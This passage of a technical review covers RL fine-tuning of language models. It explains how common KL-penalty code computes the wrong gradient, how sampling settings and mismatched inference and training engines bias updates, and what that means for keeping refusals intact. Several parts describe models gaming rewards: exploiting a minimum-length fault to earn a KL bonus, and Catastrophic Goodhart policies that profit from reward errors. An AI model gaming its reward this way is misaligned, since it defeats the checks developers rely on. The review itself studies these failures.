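The DeepSpeed bug would matter most for rare examples. Suppose a data set contains 80 demonstrations of how to handle an unusual hazard, and the program uses eight micro-batches per update. About 10 of the 80 would reach the optimizer in each pass through the data. After three passes in different random orders, about 54 would have had no effect.

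Limozin and colleagues warn that the bugs could invalidate findings in other fields that used the same frameworks. A weak SFT baseline could make a new safety method look better than it is, or make a model look harder to train than it is. Earlier mixed-policy papers reported that Llama-3.1-8B couldn't follow the full prompt, so they used a simplified one. After SFT with working code, the model followed the full prompt without difficulty.

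## The KL penalty and its gradient

Normalization and averaging determine how strongly training optimizes the reward. The KL penalty is meant to limit how far training moves the model from the reference model. Developers have usually tested the reference model, and the penalty is their main reason to expect that their findings about its refusals and honesty still hold after training. GRPO and PPO must estimate the penalty from rollouts, while DPO contains it implicitly.

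Several widely used programs correctly estimate the intended KL divergence and plot it for developers, but the gradient they take from that estimate reduces a different divergence, or none at all.

### Three estimates of one number

The exact divergence between two language models is a sum over every possible response, so programs average a simple formula over sampled responses instead. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, a blog post, explains the usual choices. For a response y sampled from the policy π, with reference policy ρ, they are

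k1 = log(π(y)/ρ(y))

k2 = ½ (log(π(y)/ρ(y)))²

k3 = ρ(y)/π(y) − 1 + log(π(y)/ρ(y))

k1 is the quantity inside the definition of the reverse KL divergence, so its average is exactly right. But it is noisy. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* points out that an estimate from samples can even come out negative, which a true divergence never is. (Some sampling settings also produce negative estimates, for a different reason.) k2 is never negative and varies less, but its average is accurate only when the two policies are close.

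k3 adds the term ρ/π − 1 to k1. Under the policy, ρ/π averages to one, so the extra term averages to zero and k3 keeps the correct average. It also cancels much of the noise and is never negative. GRPO uses k3, which is a sensible choice for measuring the divergence. Training needs its gradient, however.

### What automatic differentiation leaves out

The divergence depends on the policy in two ways. The policy's probabilities appear in the formula, and they also determine which responses the program samples. By the product rule, the gradient of the average of any estimate k therefore has two parts:

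∇E[k] = E[∇k] + E[k ∇ log π(y)]

When a programmer adds k to the loss, the differentiation software treats the sampled responses as fixed data, so it computes only E[∇k]. The value of E[∇k] depends on which KL estimate is used as k.

- **k1.** The reference doesn't depend on the parameters, so ∇k1 = ∇ log π. This averages to zero under the policy, for the same reason that subtracting an average reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged. The penalty adds noise and has no other effect on average, however large β is.
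- **k2.** By the chain rule, ∇k2 = log(π/ρ) ∇ log π, which equals k1 ∇ log π. That is the part that the software left out for k1, and since the other part was zero, it is the whole gradient of the reverse KL divergence. k2 has the wrong value and the right gradient.
- **k3.** The gradient of ρ/π is −(ρ/π) ∇ log π, so ∇k3 = (1 − ρ/π) ∇ log π. The 1 contributes zero on average. Weighting the policy's samples by ρ/π turns an average over the policy into an average over the reference, which leaves −∇ log π averaged over the reference. This is the gradient of the forward KL divergence, KL(ρ ‖ π).

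Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, derived these results and found the faulty pattern in the pseudocode for GRPO and in open-source projects such as TRL. (They use "reverse" for the divergence called forward here.) They describe k3's restraining effect as incidental. Multiplying the extra term ρ/π − 1 by any constant λ leaves the average value unchanged but multiplies the gradient by λ, so the strength of the penalty comes from a term meant only to reduce noise.

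Suppose a behavior has probability 0.001 under the reference and 0.5 under the policy, and a single logit, the log-odds of the behavior, controls the policy. The true reverse KL divergence is 2.76 nats, and its gradient with respect to that logit is 1.73.

| Estimate | Value when the behavior occurs | Value when it doesn't | Average value | Gradient when it occurs | Gradient when it doesn't | Average gradient |
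|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 6.21 | −0.69 | 2.76 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0 |
| k2 | 19.31 | 0.24 | 9.78 | 3.11 | 0.35 | 1.73 |
| k3 | 5.22 | 0.31 | 2.76 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A developer who plots k1 or k3 sees the correct 2.76. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* notes that practitioners watch this curve during training because a very large divergence usually means a bug or a broken model. The curve shows how far the policy has drifted, but not whether the penalty is pulling it back.

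### Behavior that the reference almost never shows

Let p be the probability of the behavior under the policy and p₀ its probability under the reference. With a single logit, the two gradients are

reverse: p(1 − p) · [log(p/(1 − p)) − log(p₀/(1 − p₀))]

forward: p − p₀

When p is close to p₀, the two are nearly equal. Far from the reference they differ a great deal.

| Probability under the reference | Probability under the policy | Reverse gradient | Forward gradient |
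|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 1.73 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.999 | 0.007 | 0.50 |

The top row could describe a harmful reply that training has made common. The reverse penalty pushes against it about 3.5 times as strongly as the forward penalty. The reverse gradient also grows as the reply becomes rarer under the reference. If the reference gave the reply one time in a million, the reverse gradient would double to 3.45, while the forward gradient would stay at 0.50. The forward gradient can never exceed 1, so it is nearly the same for a rare behavior as for one that the reference practically never shows.

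In the bottom row, the reference used two responses equally often, but the policy has nearly stopped using one of them. The reverse penalty then has almost no effect, while the forward penalty still pushes the policy back toward that response. A developer who mainly worries about losing an existing behavior might therefore prefer the forward penalty.

The balance between penalty and reward shows what is at stake. Suppose a faulty reward gives an extra point for a bad behavior that the reference shows in 0.1 percent of responses. Training then settles at these rates:

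| β | Bad behavior with the reverse penalty | Bad behavior with k3 in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 3.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.7% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 13% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 96% | 90% |

A designer who used the formula for the stated objective to choose β = 0.5 would expect the behavior in about 7 of every 1,000 responses but get it in half of all responses. With β = 0.1, neither penalty prevents the behavior, though the forward penalty preserves more of the alternative. With k1 in the loss, the rate of the behavior would approach 100 percent at any β.

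### Putting the penalty in the reward

The older RLHF method avoids the problem by subtracting β·k1 from the response's reward. The program then treats the penalty as a constant, like the rest of the reward, and the policy gradient multiplies it by ∇ log π. The average of k1 ∇ log π is the exact gradient of the reverse KL, so k1 works in the reward even though it is useless in the loss.

Moving k3 to the reward doesn't correct its gradient. The program now computes only the second part of the product rule, so the result is the full reverse gradient minus the forward gradient, which is the part left out. In the example with probabilities of 0.001 and 0.5, this gives 1.23 instead of 1.73. In the example with 0.5 and 0.999, it gives −0.49, so the penalty pushes the policy further from the reference. When the policy does sample the nearly abandoned response, k3 is about 493, and this penalty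 makes the response even rarer.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested all four combinations on language models. The table gives their results with rollouts from the current policy.

| Estimate and position | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Reverse | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Zero | Often unstable |
| k3 in the reward | Reverse minus forward | Collapsed |
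| k3 in the loss | Forward, token by token | Stable |

### Measured effects

Tang and Munos first used a policy that chooses among 100 options, for which they could compute the correct gradient exactly. When the only goal was to reduce the divergence, putting k1 in the loss increased the divergence, probably because the noise moved the parameters at random. Putting k3 in the loss reduced it, but more slowly than the correct gradient did. When they added a reward, the correct gradient brought the policy close to the optimum of the stated objective, and closer with more samples per update. Putting k3 in the loss instead brought the policy to the optimum for the forward penalty.

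Tang and Munos then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 7,500 mathematics problems and plotted its reward against its divergence from the reference. Using k1 in the loss gave the worst trade-off, as expected, because that penalty has no effect on average. With β = 0.001, using k3 in the loss gave a curve similar to that of the correct gradient. They suspect that the policy stayed too close to the reference for the two divergences to differ. This explanation fits the formulas for a single logit.

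To study a larger divergence, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimizing the reverse KL divergence on the smaller model's own responses. Training with the correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence, while putting k3 in the loss barely reduced it. The error therefore matters most when the policy is far from the reference, which is when developers most need the penalty.

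To test how well the trained models perform, Shah and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, with five responses of up to 1,024 tokens per prompt and β set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1. With k1 in the loss, Llama trained stably at only one of the four values of β. With k3 in the reward, both models collapsed at least partly at every value.

The two stable combinations, k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss, were compared on two mathematics tests and on college questions in physics, chemistry and biology. After 250 steps with β = 0.05, Qwen's scores with k1 in the reward were, in relative terms, 6.21 percent higher on mathematics and 19.06 percent higher on science than with k3 in the loss. Llama's were 15.94 percent higher on mathematics and 3.65 percent higher on science.

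These gains don't show that a correct gradient preserves more of the reference model's behavior. k1 in the reward may have scored higher partly because it restrained the policy less, since a smaller β gave better scores in both stable combinations and the same β doesn't produce equally strong penalties in the two. Shah and colleagues found lower forward divergence with k3 in the loss and less random outputs with k1 in the reward, but concluded that neither explained the difference in scores. They also put k3 in both the reward and the loss, which restores both parts of the gradient. With β = 0.1, every combination with a correct gradient scored higher than k3 in the loss alone. That is better evidence for the correct gradient, though it still concerns accuracy and not safety.

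### Single tokens and whole responses

So far y has stood for a single choice. The divergence of a whole response is the sum of the divergences at each token position, averaged over the text that the policy writes. An early token affects this sum directly and also through the positions it leads to. If d(s) is the log-ratio log(π/ρ) of the token at position s, the full gradient is the average of

Σ_t [d(t) + d(t+1) + … + d(T)] ∇ log π(y_t)

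where T is the last position. Programs that apply k2 separately at each token keep only d(t) inside the brackets.

Suppose the reference and the policy both open a reply to a dangerous request with "Sure" half the time. After "Sure", the reference writes a vague answer and the policy writes detailed instructions, so the KL divergence between their continuations is 5 nats. After the only other opening, they behave identically. The full gradient of the penalty on the logit for "Sure" is 0.25 × 5 = 1.25, so the penalty discourages that opening. The token-level gradient on that logit is zero, so the penalty still acts on the instructions but no longer discourages the opening that leads to them.

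Tang and Munos show that with k3 in the loss, the token-level gradient isn't part of the gradient of a divergence between whole responses. It uses the forward divergence at each position, but the preceding text comes from the policy, whereas a true forward divergence would use text from the reference. The penalty therefore pulls the policy toward abandoned behavior only in contexts that the policy still reaches. For example, if the model has stopped opening with an apology, the penalty may pull the apology back, but it doesn't train the text that would have followed.

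In the imitation experiment, the full gradient reduced the divergence faster than the best token-level version, and subtracting the average of the other samples made it faster still. *EMA Policy Gradient* nevertheless recommends token-level penalties for long reasoning. In its experiments, a 3-billion-parameter model was trained to answer questions with a search engine. GRPO averaged 31.2 percent over seven test sets, while WARP, which penalizes whole responses, averaged 10.6 percent. The two methods also differ in other ways, so the penalty may not account for the gap. Response length could help explain why the recommendations conflict, because the full gradient multiplies each token's update by a sum over all later tokens, and this sum gets noisier as responses grow.

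### Corrections in DeepSeek-V3.2 and verl

When rollouts come from an older policy μ, the penalty has a further error, because the estimates assume samples from π. DeepSeek (2025), in the report on its model DeepSeek-V3.2, describes a penalty that multiplies k3 by the importance ratio w = π/μ for each token. The program differentiates the ratio along with k3:

∇(w·k3) = w·k3 ∇ log π + w ∇k3 = w log(π/ρ) ∇ log π

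The terms with ρ/π cancel, leaving the correct gradient for the token, weighted for the older samples. The ratio w matters even when π and μ are the same, so that w equals one, because its gradient supplies the part that automatic differentiation left out. If a programmer treated w as a fixed weight, the code would correct for the age of the samples but still follow the gradient of the forward divergence.

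DeepSeek said it made the change to improve stability. The uncorrected k3 gives huge weights to tokens that are much less likely under the policy than under the reference. For a token with probability 0.5 under the reference and 0.001 under the policy, k3 multiplies ∇ log π by −499, while the correct factor is −6.2. Such a token appears about once in a thousand samples, so the update is usually tiny but occasionally very large. DeepSeek introduced the correction together with three other stabilizing measures, so we can't tell from the model's success how much this one contributed.

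The library verl offers a different fix. If a user adds a plus sign to the name of an estimate, as in "k3+", the code reports the value of k3 but uses the gradient of k2. For a long time, this option crashed as soon as training reached the KL term, while plain "k3", with its faulty gradient, ran without an error. MaxwellJryao (2026), in *[algo] fix*, a contribution the project accepted in April 2026, traced the crash to code that didn't remove the plus sign before looking up the name. It also added two tests, one of which checks that "k3+" produces exactly the gradient of k2.

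The repair works only in the loss. One of the contribution's usage examples puts "k3+" in the reward, where the program never differentiates it. The plus sign then has no effect, and the user gets k3 in the reward, which collapsed in Shah and colleagues' experiments. The example sets β to 0.001, far below the values they tested, so it might not fail as visibly.

verl's plain k3 has another quirk. For numerical stability, the code cuts off values above 10, and a value beyond the cutoff has no gradient. In the example with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.999, almost all of the forward gradient comes from the rare response, whose k3 value is 493. The cutoff removes the spike that DeepSeek describes, but it also reduces the average gradient from 0.50 to about 0.0005. The penalty then follows neither divergence.

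The exponential in k3 is riskier when the penalty is computed over a whole response. In *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective*, Ou, Han and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion language models, which refine a whole response at once instead of writing it token by token. On Sudoku, training collapsed with k1 in the loss, stalled at a low reward with k3, and was stable with k2, which reached the highest reward.

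### The case for biased penalties, or none

A forward penalty is a legitimate choice. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* shows that k3 is exactly a version of the KL divergence for distributions that need not sum to one, and treats the penalty's direction as a design choice. Tang and Munos call using k3 in the loss a bug because the reverse divergence is the stated goal of the papers and programs that use it.

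It also often trains well. In *EMA Policy Gradient*, when both penalties used a more precise estimate based on the 32 most likely tokens, forward penalties averaged 42.3 percent on the search questions, compared with 36.4 percent for reverse penalties. The forward penalty kept the model's outputs more varied for most of training. Adding a term that encourages variety raised the reverse penalty's score to 42.5 percent, so it seems to have scored lower because the outputs lost variety. Shah and colleagues found that when training on rollouts from much older policies was unstable without a penalty, either k3 in the loss or k1 in the reward stabilized it.

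Many reasoning runs drop the penalty. The developers of DAPO did so to let the model explore and to save memory, and Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* sets β to zero in its recipe for GSPO, another GRPO variant. DeepSeek reports that a weak penalty or none can work better in mathematics. Shah and colleagues got their best results without a penalty when they trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict the inputs and outputs of code. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* instead relaxes the penalty only on critical tokens, where exploration matters most.

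These results are persuasive for tasks with a reliable answer checker, where the model gains little by exploiting the reward and the penalty mostly slows learning. They are weaker evidence about training with a reward model based on human ratings, and accuracy in mathematics doesn't show whether a model still refuses dangerous requests. When β = 0, developers can at least see that there is no penalty. When k1 is in the loss, the settings file lists a penalty and the plotted divergence is correct, so developers may rely on the penalty even though it doesn't restrain the model.

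### What a correct penalty still allows

A model can stop refusing a prompt even when a correct KL penalty keeps the divergence at its target, since that change may add only a few nats on that prompt. The target also doesn't constrain the direction of change, because a shift toward honesty can increase the divergence as much as a shift toward deception.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that a KL penalty can fail even more completely when the reward contains errors. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that large ones become rare only slowly, some policies earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original model. If the errors are light-tailed, meaning that extreme ones are exceedingly rare, loosening the penalty lets the optimal policy become as useful as the designer likes.

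Suppose the chance that a response's reward is too high by more than t points is 1/t³. About one response in 10¹⁸ then has an error above a million. A policy that gives such responses a total probability of 0.001, and otherwise behaves like the reference, raises its expected reward by at least 1,000 points, while its divergence from the reference is only about 0.03 nats. These responses may be worthless, yet no practical β would make the penalty outweigh the gain. If the errors followed a standard normal distribution instead, the same shift would produce a divergence of roughly 500 million nats.

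Kwa and colleagues searched for extreme scores in existing reward models and found the results consistent with light-tailed errors. They warn that errors in future sources of reward may not be light-tailed, because heavy-tailed distributions are common in real-world applications.

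## Sampling temperature, truncation and mismatched copies of the model

The KL estimates in the previous section are averages over the policy's own responses. In practice, the responses rarely come from exactly the distribution used to compute their probabilities. Developers change the sampling settings to get more varied or more coherent text, and large training systems generate responses with one program and compute updates with another. Either practice can bias the update, and some sampling settings turn the KL penalty into a bonus.

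### Temperature, top-k and top-p

Temperature sampling divides the model's logits by a number T before converting them into probabilities. This has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to one. A temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution, and a temperature above 1 flattens it. Temperature 0 means greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token.

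Truncation removes unlikely tokens altogether. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both then rescale the remaining probabilities. The table applies these settings to a position with four possible tokens.

| Setting | Token A | Token B | Token C | Token D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, no truncation | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.050 |
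| Temperature 0.5 | 0.685 | 0.247 | 0.062 | 0.007 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.379 | 0.294 | 0.208 | 0.120 |
| Top-k with k = 2 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-p with p = 0.9 | 0.526 | 0.316 | 0.158 | 0 |

Each row is a policy that training can improve. But the program has to compute log-probabilities under the same policy it sampled from, by dividing the logits by the same T or removing the same tokens. The effective objective is then the expected reward at those sampling settings.

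Suppose a policy gives two responses probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and both earn a reward of 1. The average update should be zero because neither response is better. The gradient of log π with respect to the log-odds of the first response is 0.3 for the first response and −0.7 for the second, which averages to zero under the policy. If the program samples at temperature 0.5 but computes log-probabilities at temperature 1, it draws the responses with probabilities 0.845 and 0.155, and the average becomes 0.145. Training then makes the more likely response even more likely, although both earn the same reward.

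Subtracting the average reward removes this error when the model makes only one choice. The error remains in longer responses because the program subtracts one average for the whole prompt. After a good opening, the expected reward is above that average, so the later tokens have a positive advantage on average and training sharpens the policy there, whereas training flattens the policy after a bad opening because the expected reward is below the average.

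### A penalty that becomes a bonus

Let the reference give the same two responses probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The reverse KL divergence is

0.7 log(0.7/0.8) + 0.3 log(0.3/0.2) ≈ 0.028

The usual estimate, k1, is −0.134 for the first response and 0.405 for the second. If the sampler runs at temperature 0.5 while the program computes log-probabilities at temperature 1, the estimate averages

0.845 × (−0.134) + 0.155 × 0.405 ≈ −0.050

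The program subtracts β times this number from the reward, so the policy earns a bonus of 0.05β although it differs from the reference.

This does limited harm at a single choice. If the program also subtracts the average, the penalty still pushes the policy toward the reference, but with a gradient of 0.071β instead of the correct 0.113β. The bonus matters more in long responses because every token adds to it. If each token resembled the example and β were 0.1, 200 more tokens could add one point to a response's reward.

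A developer who plots k3 would get no warning, because k3 is never negative and its average on the same samples, 0.019, looks like a small, ordinary divergence.

Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* for the TRL library attributes negative KL values to generation settings. With top-k sampling, the policy can flatten its distribution until the top tokens are less likely than under the reference, but the sampler still picks them. Top-p causes a similar error. If the kept tokens have a total probability of 0.9, the sampler draws each of them with a log-probability 0.105 higher than the program records, so the KL estimate is 0.105 too low at that position.

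The FAQ's other example is a minimum response length, which makes the sampler ignore the end-of-text token until the response is long enough. The FAQ describes the policy lowering that token's probability, but this would raise the KL estimate. To exploit the minimum length, the policy would have to raise the probability instead. Suppose the policy puts 0.99 on the blocked token and the reference puts 0.01 on it, and both divide the rest in the same proportions. Every token that the sampler can pick then contributes log(0.01/0.99), or −4.6. Twenty such tokens total −92 nats, which adds 9.2 points of reward when β = 0.1.

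Hugging Face warns that exploiting such a fault can be much easier for the model than learning the reward. It recommends sampling without top-k, top-p or a minimum length during training.

### Keeping the truncation mask

DeepSeek kept top-p and top-k truncation when it trained DeepSeek-V3.2 because truncation avoids training on extremely unlikely tokens. DeepSeek acknowledges in its report that truncation also gives the old and current policies different "action spaces", or sets of possible tokens, which violates the assumptions of importance sampling. Its remedy, Keep Sampling Mask, records which tokens the sampler allowed at each position and applies the same mask to the current policy during training.

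In the top-p row of the table, the sampler picks token A with probability 0.526. Without the mask, the training code would assign it 0.5, so its importance ratio would be 0.95 before any update. With the mask, the ratio is 1. DeepSeek reports that combining top-p with the mask kept the model's language consistent during training.

The mask also limits what training can correct. Suppose token D opens a harmful reply. D is never sampled, so no reward penalizes it, and the masked gradient only moves probability among A, B and C. Other updates may change D's probability through shared parameters, but none of them targets it. If D keeps its probability of 0.05 and a service later runs the model without top-p, about one reply in 20 will open with D.

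The sampler and the training code can also condition on different text. *RTPO* (2026) describes this mismatch in agents that work over many turns. To save space, the rollout program gives the model a shortened or summarized history, while the training program computes probabilities from the full history. The denominator of the importance ratio then comes from a different distribution than the one that produced the token. The bias grows in later turns, as the omitted history gets longer.

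### Why two copies of the same model disagree

An inference engine such as vLLM or SGLang generates the rollouts, and a training engine such as FSDP or Megatron computes the gradients. Even with identical settings and text, the two engines rarely agree on token probabilities. In a blog post, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported that, with the same parameters, vLLM gave certain tokens a probability of 1 and FSDP gave them 0.

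Part of the gap came from sampling settings, because the version of vLLM in use did not return the adjusted probabilities it had sampled from. A later talk, *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch In Modern RL Systems* (2025), reported that patching vLLM to return them and running its final layer at higher precision helped, but a gap remained.

The rest comes from arithmetic. Most training uses BF16, a 16-bit number format in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. Adding 0.003 to 1 twice gives 1, because each sum rounds back down, but adding the two small numbers first gives 0.006, and 1.006 rounds up to 1.0078. The order of addition therefore affects the result. Each engine has its own kernels (low-level GPU routines), which add numbers in different orders, and the order can also change with batch size.

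Mixture-of-experts models amplify these differences. At each layer, the model picks the experts with the highest scores, so a tiny rounding difference can send a token through different experts and change everything computed afterward.

The gap varies with the setup. The largest probability difference reported in the talk was 1.0 for a 32-billion-parameter model and about 0.4 for a 0.5-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics. It grew with response length and with how differently the engines split the model across GPUs.

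Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, a September paper, looked for the source of the largest errors. Let p be a token's probability in the training engine, and let ε be the difference between the log-odds that the two engines give it. The importance ratio that corrects for the mismatch is then exactly

p + (1 − p) exp(ε)

If ε is 1, the ratio is 2.55 for a token with p = 0.1 but only 1.02 for a token with p = 0.99. The typical size of the measured ε hardly depended on how likely the token was, so the same numerical disagreement distorts the ratio most for unlikely tokens. In a dense model, which sends every token through the same network, ε stayed close to zero, as expected from rounding errors. In the mixture-of-experts model, ε had a heavy tail, which grew heavier when the engines chose different experts at more layers.

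Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion by a different route in *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning*. If rounding changes each logit by at most a small amount δ, the log-probability of a token with probability p changes by at most about 2δ(1 − p). They also showed mathematically that the inference engine tends to sample tokens whose probability it overestimates, and that this bias is strongest for unlikely tokens. The heavy tail that Yu and colleagues measured suggests that the assumption of a small bound fits dense models better than mixtures of experts.

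### How the mismatch changes the objective

Let π now be the policy as the training engine computes it and μ the policy as the inference engine runs it. The correct gradient is the average of r ∇ log π over responses from π. The program averages the same quantity over responses from μ. Rewriting that average in terms of π gives

E_μ[r ∇ log π] = E_π[(μ/π) r ∇ log π]

The program therefore behaves as if every reward were multiplied by μ/π. For a whole response, this ratio is the product of the ratios for each token. If μ exceeds π by 0.2 percent on every token, a 1,000-token response gets about 7.4 times its proper weight.

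Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking*, express the error as an extra term in the objective. Let X be a token's normal contribution to the objective. The average of a product is the product of the averages plus the covariance, and μ/π averages to one under π. The program therefore maximizes approximately

stated objective + the sum over tokens of Cov(X, μ/π)

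Training can raise the second term by making high-scoring tokens coincide with tokens that the inference engine overrates. Dong and colleagues argue that this is why the gap between the engines often widens during training, although both load the same parameters after every update. In their test on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, the gap grew more slowly when they reweighted the tokens to remove part of the extra term, without changing either engine.

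They also found that the gap tended to grow faster with tighter clipping of individual tokens, while clipping whole responses did not produce abnormal growth. PPO-style clipping may therefore widen the gap in some models.

These experiments do not show whether the mismatch alone can ruin a training run. To test this, *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) introduced VeXact, an inference engine that uses the training engine's kernels and a fixed order of addition, so its probabilities match the training engine's bit for bit. The researchers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with REINFORCE, making one update per batch to rule out problems from outdated rollouts.

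| Inference engine | Training reward at the end | AIME 2024 score at the end |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM | 0.255 | 0.067 |
| VeXact | 0.753 | 0.534 |

The vLLM run reached a reward of 0.574 and an AIME score of 0.293, then began to decline after step 280. The engine was the only difference between the two runs, so the mismatch must have caused the collapse.

In GRPO training of a 1.7-billion-parameter model, reward fell under both common ways of getting the old policy's probability for the importance ratio. Recomputing the probability in the training engine ignores the mismatch, and the reward eventually fell almost to zero. Taking it from vLLM puts the right distribution in the denominator, but the reward still dropped to about 0.4. With VeXact, the reward stayed near 0.93. When the reward was already falling in the recomputation run, the KL estimates between the old and new policies still looked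 almost the same as in the VeXact run.

A smaller test suggests why using vLLM's probabilities wasn't enough. During the first 10 steps of training on grade-school problems, 17.3 percent of the tokens changed probability in the direction opposite to the sign of their advantage, compared with none with VeXact.

### Corrections and what they cost

The standard correction multiplies each token's update by the ratio π/μ. This ratio can be huge where the engines disagree, so Yao and colleagues used truncated importance sampling (TIS), which replaces it with min(π/μ, C) for a fixed cap C. Among the variants they compared on a 0.5-billion-parameter model, only TIS worked consistently. Uncapped ratios amplified the noise in the gradient and made training unstable.

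TIS also made 8-bit rollouts usable. Generation took about 70 percent of the training time for the 32-billion-parameter model, and generating in 8-bit arithmetic is faster but widens the mismatch. Training on 8-bit rollouts with TIS performed as well as training on BF16 rollouts with TIS, and better than training on BF16 rollouts without it. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, where the mismatch was small, TIS didn't always help but did no harm.

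TIS leaves two kinds of bias. First, it gives too little weight to tokens whose ratio exceeds the cap. Second, as *Beyond Precision* (2026) points out, a per-token ratio corrects only for the choice of that token, not for the preceding text, which the inference engine also generated. Using the ratio of the whole response removes the second bias, but that ratio has very high variance.

Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, reduced the mismatch itself by switching the training and inference engines from BF16 to FP16. BF16 uses 8 bits for the size of a number and 7 for its fraction. FP16, an older format, uses 5 and 10, so it has eight times the precision but a much smaller range. Pretraining needs the range, but Qi and colleagues argue that fine-tuning mostly doesn't. Scaling up the loss, a standard technique, keeps small gradients from rounding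 to zero. The switch made the mismatch over whole responses about 24 times smaller.

The methods were compared in two frameworks, verl and Oat, on 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved between 20 and 80 percent of the time. A sound algorithm should be able to reach nearly 100 percent accuracy on these problems in training.

| Method | Best training accuracy | Stability |
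|---|---|---|
| GRPO in BF16 | 73% in verl, 84% in Oat | Collapsed |
| GRPO with TIS in BF16 | 82% in verl, 88% in Oat | Collapsed later |
| GRPO that drops responses with large ratios, in BF16 | 95% | Stable but slow |
| Plain policy gradient with importance ratios, in FP16 | 99% | Stable |

On AIME 2024, the stable BF16 method scored 34 percent, against 39 percent for FP16. Training in BF16 with 32-bit inference was also stable, but inference was almost three times slower. The mismatch grew before the runs that collapsed did so, so it could serve as an early warning. FP16 had little effect on the model's accuracy before training, which supports the view that the gains came from consistency between the engines and not from better answers.

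Yu and colleagues found a much smaller benefit from FP16 in three mixture-of-experts models. They also tested their own correction, calibrated importance sampling (CIS), which caps each token's ratio at 1 + λ(1 − p), with λ = 2.3. The cap is about 3.1 for a token with p = 0.1 and about 1.02 for one with p = 0.99. The scores are percentages averaged over five mathematics benchmarks and three training runs.

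| Model | No correction | Exact token ratio | TIS | FP16 | CIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 31.0 | 32.5 | 31.4 | 31.0 | 34.8 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 35.8 | 35.5 | 36.0 | 36.1 | 37.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 68.3 | 68.7 | 69.1 | 68.5 | 69.9 |

Many of these gaps are within the variation between runs. The two studies also used different tests. Yu and colleagues trained on grade-school problems, where the uncorrected runs did not collapse, so FP16 had less room to improve them. Higher precision also doesn't guarantee that the engines use the same experts. But Qi and colleagues found that FP16 made training Qwen3-30B-A3B more stable, so it can help mixture-of-experts models in some settings.

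A badly chosen correction can do more damage than the mismatch. When Yu and colleagues lowered the fixed cap of TIS from 2 to 1.13 on the smallest model, the average score fell from 31.4 to 8.9. When they kept CIS's upper cap but also raised very small ratios, the average was 6.0. Both scores are far below the untrained model's 28.9.

| Correction | Bias that remains | Variance or other cost |
|---|---|---|
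| None | All of the mismatch | None added |
| Exact ratio for the whole response | None, for the training engine's policy | Extreme in long responses |
| Exact ratio for each token | The preceding text still comes from the inference engine | High when a few ratios are huge |
| TIS | The same, plus too little weight above the cap | Limited by the cap |
| CIS | The same two kinds, but less of the second on very unlikely tokens | Limited by the cap |
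| Dropping responses with large ratios | Training ignores some responses | High, with slow learning |
| FP16 in both engines | Whatever mismatch is left | A smaller range of numbers |

Developers can combine these methods. In the VeXact experiments, TIS and a rule that rejects whole responses with a large accumulated mismatch together came close to the run without any mismatch. verl's *Rollout Correction* documentation now lists truncation and rejection as options, for tokens or whole responses. A single setting may not suit a whole run. *AIS* (2026) finds that the mismatch from 8-bit rollouts changes during training and proposes adjusting the strength of the correction as it does.

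Li and colleagues accept a different objective. In both engines, they remove every token whose probability is below about two millionths of the most likely token's, then train the resulting policy. This excludes the tokens with the least reliable ratios but adds a bias that the researchers can bound. Training never directly discourages the removed tokens, a limitation this method shares with DeepSeek's mask, though on a far smaller scale.

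### Which copy should improve

A perfect importance ratio would make the update correct for π, the policy in the training engine. Users get their responses from an inference engine. Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies*, argue that training should therefore aim to improve μ. If J is the expected reward and k counts the updates, the improvement in μ has three parts:

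J(μ_{k+1}) − J(μ_k) = [J(μ_{k+1}) − J(π_{k+1})] + [J(π_{k+1}) − J(π_k)] + [J(π_k) − J(μ_k)]

Standard training targets only the change in J(π), which is the middle of the three parts that add up to the change in J(μ). Suppose an update raises J(π) from 0.60 to 0.63 while J(μ) falls from 0.59 to 0.57. The three parts are J(μ) − J(π) after the update (−0.06), the change in J(π) (+0.03), and J(π) − J(μ) before the update (+0.01). The training engine's policy has improved, but the model that users will get has become worse by 0.02.

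The method first computes a candidate update with TIS, which accounts for the last two parts. It then loads the candidate into the inference engine and estimates the first part from the two engines' probabilities. If the inference engine assigns too little probability to good responses or too much to bad ones, the method discards the update and returns to the previous checkpoint. In tests with 8-bit rollouts on models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, it had the best average scores of the methods compared and made training steadier.

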